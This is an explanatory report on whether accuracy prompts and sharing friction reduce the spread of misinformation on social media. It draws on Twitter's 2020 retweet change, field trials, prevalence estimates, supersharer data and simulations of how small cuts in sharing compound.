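The difference by politics was much larger. Retweets fell by about 20% for left-wing outlets and about 5% for right-wing ones, although Twitter had not set out to favour either side. If each side had started with 1,000 retweets a day, the left would now have 800 and the right 950, and the right's share would have risen from 50% to 54%.

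#### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Twitter made the change for everyone at once, so no randomly chosen group kept the old button. Ershov and Morales had to compare retweets before and after the change. This can provide good evidence of an immediate effect if retweets are steady beforehand and drop suddenly on the day, because any other cause would have to coincide with the change. The method is much less useful for judging how long the effect lasted, because the further one looks past 20 October, the more the election and other news could have altered what people shared.

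Comparing groups of outlets removes some of this uncertainty. If a busy news day raises retweets of left-wing and right-wing outlets by the same percentage, it cannot explain why retweets fell by 20% for one group and 5% for the other. But in the last two weeks of a campaign, some events will have excited one side more than the other. A story that delighted conservatives in late October could have kept retweets of right-wing outlets high and hidden part of the fall.

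Ershov and Morales tested other explanations, including bots, the outlets' hostility to technology companies, and differences in the tone of the outlets' tweets, but none accounted for the gap. Among individual users who shared news, conservatives also changed their behaviour less than liberals did. In the most useful check, which compared college football teams, retweets fell less for teams in mostly Republican counties than for teams in Democratic ones. Campaign news is unlikely to have caused that difference, so conservatives were probably more inclined to ignore the prompt.

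In the advertising trial on Twitter, by contrast, the effect of accuracy prompts did not differ detectably between the two parties. People may resent friction more than a reminder, or the difference may lie in the users, since everyone in that trial had a history of sharing questionable material. The retweet change is evidence that adding effort without mentioning truth can reduce sharing without making it more discerning. The survey experiment by Guriev and colleagues supports this, as an extra click had far less effect than a warning.

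### Prompts and friction on the platforms in 2026

Twitter withdrew the quote-tweet prompt in December 2020. Facebook and Twitter have also reminded users to open an article before sharing it. These reminders are about reading rather than accuracy, but someone who opens an article may find that it doesn't support its headline.

In 2022, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues listed four kinds of post that triggered a confirmation screen on Facebook: posts about COVID-19, posts about vaccines, news stories more than 90 days old, and articles that outside fact-checkers had found false. It is unclear how many of these screens Facebook still shows in 2026. There is little sign that any large platform regularly shows the kind of accuracy prompt researchers have tested.

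Platforms have cut back on fact-checking. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its programme in the United States. Under that programme, Facebook labelled posts that fact-checkers had found false, warned people who tried to share them and sometimes showed them to fewer users. Lin, Garro and colleagues found that people almost stopped sharing such posts once fact-checkers had identified them. Part of that drop may have happened anyway, because interest in most stories fades within days, but the drop was far steeper than any that accuracy prompts have produced.

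Confirmation screens for false articles also depend on fact-checkers, whereas accuracy prompts can work on new stories that no one has checked yet. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Hause Lin argues that prompts could have a much larger effect if platforms designed them to reach more people over longer periods. The large trials tested only advertisements, which would be easier to scroll past than a banner or a full-screen message.

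## What small effects are worth against the spread of false news

On Facebook and Twitter, accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation by about 2% to 6% at best. The argument that this is too little to matter rests on four claims: false news is a small part of most people's feeds, a small number of users share most of it, people who believe a false story have no reason to hold back when reminded about accuracy, and the reminder soon wears off. If all four are true, prompts reduce a small problem slightly and briefly, mostly among people who contribute little to it.

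Supporters reply that prompts are cheap, can reach every user and don't require anyone to decide which posts are false. They also point out that preventing one share prevents the shares it would have led to, so a small initial reduction could have a larger effect as a story spreads.

### How much false news people see

The usual evidence that false news is rare comes from studies that classify news by its source. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, collected estimates for several countries. Unreliable sources made up 0.7% to 6% of online news consumption in the United States, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the United Kingdom. They made up 0.15% of everything Americans read and watched, including television. These estimates leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that the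 estimates may not hold in poorer countries.

Visits to untrustworthy websites have also become less common. About 44% of Americans visited one during the 2016 election campaign and 26% during the 2020 campaign, according to Stanford News' *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites*. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which used the browsing records of 1,069 adults, found that the decline continued in 2024. Still, the 2020 figure implies that nearly 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits, or about 22 each.

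Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports much higher figures for six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025 about health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. The researchers drew 500 posts per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection. False or misleading posts made up about 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

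These are percentages of posts on five topics that attract misinformation, not of everything in a feed. If a fifth of the posts someone saw on TikTok were on those topics, and none of the rest were misleading, 5% of the whole feed would be misleading. On most platforms, the researchers found posts by searching for keywords, half of which were phrases that often or mostly appear in misleading claims, such as "climate scam". *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of keywords can add considerably to the uncertainty of such estimates.

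Still, a person who follows a contested subject may see far more falsehoods than the national averages. In *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), tweets that cited reliable sources had only about three times the exposure of tweets that cited unreliable ones (18.3% against 5.6% of all exposure to tweets about the pandemic).

Counting only outright falsehoods can also miss the most harmful material. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, lists a study of 13,206 links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total, while links from low-credibility sites received 5.1%. The researchers estimated that unflagged misleading vaccine content discouraged vaccination 46 times as much as the flagged content.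 One such unflagged story reached nearly 55 million people. An accuracy prompt would do little about a misleading story whose headline is literally true, because a reader who considers whether the headline is accurate may correctly decide that it is.

The claim that false news is rare is therefore well supported for people's overall news consumption, but much less so for social media posts on health or war. The rarity of false news does not show that it is harmless, but it does limit how much any measure aimed only at false news can improve what the average person reads.

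### A few users share most of it

Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. Sharing of ordinary political news was less concentrated, with 11,199 people accounting for 80% of it. These supersharers of fake news were disproportionately women, older adults and Republicans, and their accounts did not seem to be automated. Their posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform.

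Suppose a prompt reduces false sharing by 10% among everyone except the supersharers, whom it does not affect. Total false sharing then falls by only 2%, because everyone else accounts for a fifth of it. If the prompt also reduces the supersharers' false sharing by 2%, the total falls by 3.6%. The average effect per person, which most surveys measure, can therefore be much larger than the effect on the total number of false posts.

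In the Facebook trial, prompts worked on people who had recently shared misinformation, but the trial left it unclear whether they work on the most persistent sharers. Even if they don't, a supersharer's post reaches beyond that person's followers only if other people pass it on, and a prompt might influence those people.

Platforms could instead act against the few accounts responsible. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated a rule that removes verified accounts after they help spread three false stories. Engagement with misinformation fell by 12.7% (interval 2.3% to 23%). Extending the rule to smaller accounts had a pronounced effect only when it covered accounts with around 10,000 followers, which would mean removing a great many people.

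### Believers and fading reminders

In the survey experiments, prompts had the least effect on false stories that people believed. People who believe such stories may also see the most false news. Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, found that Americans who had visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won the 2020 election. The sites may have persuaded them, or people who already doubted the result may have sought out the sites. Either way, the people who see the most false news would have less reason to respond to a prompt.

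This limits what prompts can do without making them useless, since some people do share stories that they would reject on reflection.

Occasional prompts on Facebook had no detectable lasting effect, but the effect of daily prompts on Twitter did not clearly weaken during the campaign. No trial has lasted long enough to show whether people would eventually ignore the prompts.

The effects of other brief messages also fade. In a 2022 experiment, Americans who had read fact-checks, media literacy tips or news reports about misinformation no longer differed from a control group a week later. Fading is therefore a reason to expect little from any single message, including an accuracy prompt.

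### What a cheap reminder has in its favour

The best practical argument for prompts is that they can affect the first person who considers sharing a post, while measures that target particular posts have to wait until someone has examined them. *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread* (Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama, 2026) cites research that puts the half-life of engagement with a tweet at about 80 minutes. Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and rate, appear several days after a post on average.

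Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated how delays in removing false stories affect their spread. Removing every post about a false story within 30 minutes reduced the total number of posts by 93.8%, but waiting four hours lowered the reduction to 55.6%. Both figures assume that the platform catches every false story, and the benefit shrinks greatly if it catches only a fifth of them. Some claims also take work to check. A statistician assessing an allegation of odd patterns in vote counts, for example, has to gather and analyse the data.

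Prompts also require less of users than training does, because they take only a moment to read. In one YouTube campaign, about 18% of roughly 5.4 million people watched at least 30 seconds of a video meant to inoculate them against manipulation. But prompts don't automatically reach everyone either. About 40% of the people assigned to prompts in the main Twitter experiments never saw one. To reach all users, a platform would have to build prompts into its design, and its managers would have to accept the annoyance.

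### How small cuts can compound

Suppose that each share of a story leads, on average, to R further shares. One original post leads to R shares, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the chain dies out, and the total number of shares, counting the original post, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If a prompt makes everyone 10% less likely to pass the story on, R falls to 0.9 times its old value. More generally, if c is the proportional cut in sharing, the total falls by a proportion of

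cR/(1 − R + cR)

| R before the prompt | Total shares | Total after a 10% cut | Total after a 2% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 (−9%) | 1.96 (−2%) |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 (−29%) | 4.6 (−7%) |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 (−47%) | 8.5 (−15%) |

When each share leads to an average of 0.9 more (R = 0.9), a 10% cut in sharing nearly halves a story's total shares, because the cut applies at every step and the losses compound. When R is 0.5, the chain is too short for the losses to compound much. Small cuts therefore reduce spread most for stories that are close to sustaining themselves.

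If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because the story keeps growing until it runs out of people who might share it. To make such a story die out, a prompt has to cut R by a fraction larger than 1 − 1/R, which brings it below 1. If R is 1.5, the cut has to be more than a third, far more than accuracy prompts have achieved on a platform.

The calculation also assumes that R stays the same at each step and that the prompt affects everyone equally, including the heaviest sharers. Real stories lose their novelty, and the same people see them more than once. Simulations can account for some of this.

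### A simulation of election rumours

Bak-Coleman and colleagues based their simulation on 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 American election. Their model runs in five-minute steps. Each post adds to a story's "virality" according to how many followers the poster has, and virality determines how many posts to expect in the next step. Virality decays as people tire of the story or move on. The researchers estimated the rates of growth and decay separately for each burst, then reran all the bursts with various countermeasures.

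They represented a prompt, or any similar nudge, by shrinking every poster's audience by a fixed percentage, as if that proportion of followers had become immune to the story. The fall in the total number of posts was larger than the nudge itself. The simple formula gives almost the same results if R is set to 0.78:

| Cut in individual sharing | Fall in total posts in the simulation (89% interval) | Fall according to the formula, R = 0.78 |
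|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2% (3.0 to 24.3) | 15% |
| 10% | 26.4% (18.1 to 33.5) | 26% |
| 20% | 40.3% (34.0 to 45.1) | 41% |
| 40% | 55.6% (50.9 to 59.0) | 59% |

This supports the claim that small cuts can compound, but only for stories that spread rapidly. The researchers selected bursts of fast growth, and most false posts probably never grow that fast. For an ordinary false post with a lower R, the gain from compounding would be smaller. The researchers also left out 90 of the 544 bursts they identified, mainly because the model did not fit them well.

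The size of the nudge's effect also matters. With R at 0.78, a lasting cut of 3.7%, the average in the main Twitter experiments, would reduce the total by about 12%. Meta measured a fall in misinformation posts of 0.15% over three weeks, during which the effect mostly wore off. A lasting cut of that size would reduce the total by only about 0.5%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough at a realistic strength, but that several together could be. They simulated a modest package with four parts:

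- a nudge that reduces individual sharing by 10%;
- a "circuit breaker" that lowers the virality of 5% of stories by a tenth after two hours;
- removal of a fifth of those slowed stories after four hours;
- a ban on repeat offenders who are verified or have more than 100,000 followers.

Together these measures reduced the number of posts by 53.3%. The nudge alone reduced it by 26.4%, so the package would achieve less if the nudge were as weak as those in the field trials.

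### A simulation on a network of followers

Furutani and colleagues reached a less hopeful result with a model that includes who follows whom. They used a network of 14,991 Twitter accounts with about 4.3 million follower links between them, recorded in 2017. When an account shares a false story, it has one chance to pass it on to each follower who has not yet shared it. The probability that a follower v shares the story is

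p = η × sᵥ

where η is how contagious the story is and sᵥ is how susceptible the follower is to misinformation. The researchers set each person's susceptibility equal to the proportion of their news links that went to low-credibility sites. They chose η = 0.026, along with an average delay of about four hours, because these values best matched the growth of 288 widely shared tweets from 2010. Each simulated story started with an influential account that linked only to low-credibility sites.

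In this model, a prompt or a pause lowers every user's susceptibility by 14.3%. Furutani and colleagues based that figure on survey data from one of the first accuracy-prompt experiments by Pennycook and colleagues and from Fazio's experiment with written explanations. They also modelled an inoculation lesson that lowers susceptibility by 20.4% in a fifth of users, and warning notes that lower it by 34.2% but arrive after 80% of the spread has happened.

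Each measure alone reduced the number of people who shared the story by about 5% to 10%, and all three together reduced it by about 18%. Making all three moderately stronger brought the reduction to about 25%, as did giving the lessons to more people and starting the notes earlier. Both changes together brought it to about 30%.

Here the collective effect of a nudge is smaller than the individual effect, the opposite of what Bak-Coleman and colleagues found, probably because people can see the same story many times. Accounts in the network have an average of nearly 290 followers within it, so a popular story can reach the same person repeatedly. Suppose someone follows 20 accounts that share a story, and each share gives that person a 10% chance of sharing it too. The chance that they share it at some point is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a nudge lowers each 10% chance by 14.3%, to about 8.6%, the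 overall chance is still 83%.

Furutani and colleagues' model combines the network, the story's contagiousness and people's susceptibility into a single number, Λ (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of sharing probabilities). By their approximation, a story dies out if Λ is below 1, a threshold similar to R = 1. A nudge that reaches everyone multiplies Λ by 1 minus the nudge's strength. A nudge of 14.3% could therefore stop only stories whose Λ is below about 1.17, which are already close to dying out.

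The model's input of 14.3% is also generous. It exceeds the pooled 10% for accuracy prompts in American surveys, probably because Fazio's longer explanation task raises the average. It is about four times the 3.7% in the main Twitter experiments and more than five times the 2.6% among recent sharers on Facebook. If the collective effect shrinks in proportion, a nudge of 3.7% would reduce the spread by only about 1% to 3%. The nudge also stays at full strength throughout the model, whereas a single reminder soon wears off.

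Neither simulation establishes how much prompts would reduce the spread of false news on a real platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used recent, detailed data on false stories but left out the network, since no one outside Twitter could tell which posts its software showed to whom. Furutani and colleagues included a network, but they took the speed of spread from tweets of all kinds in 2010 and included only accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility link. Both teams assumed that a cut in what survey participants say they would share carries over to what people actually share, but field trials suggest that most of it does not.

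### Friction without a lesson

Friction might reduce sharing without improving the mix of posts. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) explored this concern in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, using simulated users who either post something new or share something from their feed. Each post has separate levels of quality and appeal, and users normally prefer to share appealing posts. Friction stops a proportion of attempts to share.

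In the model, friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not raise their average quality, because the model is designed so that friction blocks good and bad posts alike. But the same thing happened when Twitter changed its retweet button in 2020, which reduced sharing without improving the mix of good and bad posts.

The researchers then let some users learn from the interruption, for example through a short quiz, and choose posts by quality from then on. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), the preprint of the article, the best results came when friction stopped about one in ten attempts to share. If everyone who met it learned, average quality rose by more than a third. More friction did not help, because it also blocked good posts from users who had learned.

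The simulation assumes that a quiz teaches people to recognise quality and that they apply the lesson. This needs to be tested, and the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (November 2025) described a field test as the researchers' next step. Until someone runs one, the model is mainly a reason not to judge friction only by how much it reduces sharing.

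### Other measures with the same aim

In *Combating misinformation*, Fazio and colleagues tested nine measures in the same setting with 33,233 Americans, which allows a fairer comparison than separate experiments do. The headlines covered health and politics and were true, false or misleading. Many of the measures improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. Platforms therefore have alternatives to prompts. The choice still seems to matter, since Gollwitzer and colleagues found that prompts did less than labels or tips.

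A platform can also slow down posts instead of people. X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that a user will reply, retweet, like and so on. Li and Gao argue in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) that this lets a post rise on quick reactions alone. In their data from the 2024 election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46% of the engagement with high-credibility tweets that had drawn as many reactions. They simulated a rule that holds a post back unless it is predicted to attract enough replies and quote tweets, which take more effort. The rule shifted exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing total engagement, whereas changing the weights did little or made things worse. No platform has tested the rule on real users, and posts that provoke angry arguments might pass it easily.

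#### Promoting reliable news

Acerbi and colleagues question whether fighting falsehoods should be the priority at all. They score a population's news by taking the percentage of items that are reliable and accepted, and subtracting the percentage that are misinformation and accepted. Their starting assumptions are that 5% of news is misinformation, that people accept 30% of it, and that they accept 60% of reliable news:

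95 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.30 = 55.5

Based on their simulations, they report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point improves the score about as much as eliminating all belief in misinformation. Under the formula, eliminating belief in misinformation adds 1.5 to the score and one more point of acceptance adds 0.95, so it would take about 1.6 points to match. The two results probably differ because the simulation gives each person an acceptance rate that varies around the average but cannot fall below zero, so an average "set to zero" comes out at about 8%.

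The argument still holds after this correction, but it depends heavily on how common misinformation is. To match the benefit of eliminating belief in misinformation, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 5.3 points if misinformation made up 15% of what people saw, and by 10 points if it made up 25%. Fighting falsehoods therefore looks more worthwhile for someone who gets health information mostly from TikTok than for the average news reader.

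The score also counts every item equally, so a false claim that leads someone to refuse a vaccine counts the same as a true report about a local election. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report can counter each false one, so believing the truth does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. That holds only if the same people see both. The model also doesn't show that raising trust is feasible. Some experiments have raised trust by explaining how journalists covered a story, or by pairing fact-checks with articles defending journalism, but labels that rate the reliability of news sources have often had no effect.

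#### The cost in scepticism

Warnings about misinformation can also reduce belief in true news. The 2022 experiment whose effects faded within a week included 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Participants either saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, or were in a control group. They then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale. Most of the messages made Americans and Poles more sceptical of the true claims. Most also reduced Americans' belief in the false claims, but in Poland only the fact-checks clearly did so. Effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

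One type of fact-check, which emphasised who had made a false claim, lowered Americans' ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11, so discernment improved. But if 5% of the claims someone sees are false, the total loss of belief in true claims is nearly six times that in false ones. The two would be equal only if about 23% of the claims were false. This calculation assumes the effect applies to every claim the person sees, and the experiment used only five claims.

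None of the messages was an accuracy prompt, and prompts may do less harm in this respect. They don't include a claim that false news is widespread. In the pooled American surveys, they left the sharing of true headlines almost unchanged, although Plank's reanalysis of the 16-country data found a small fall.
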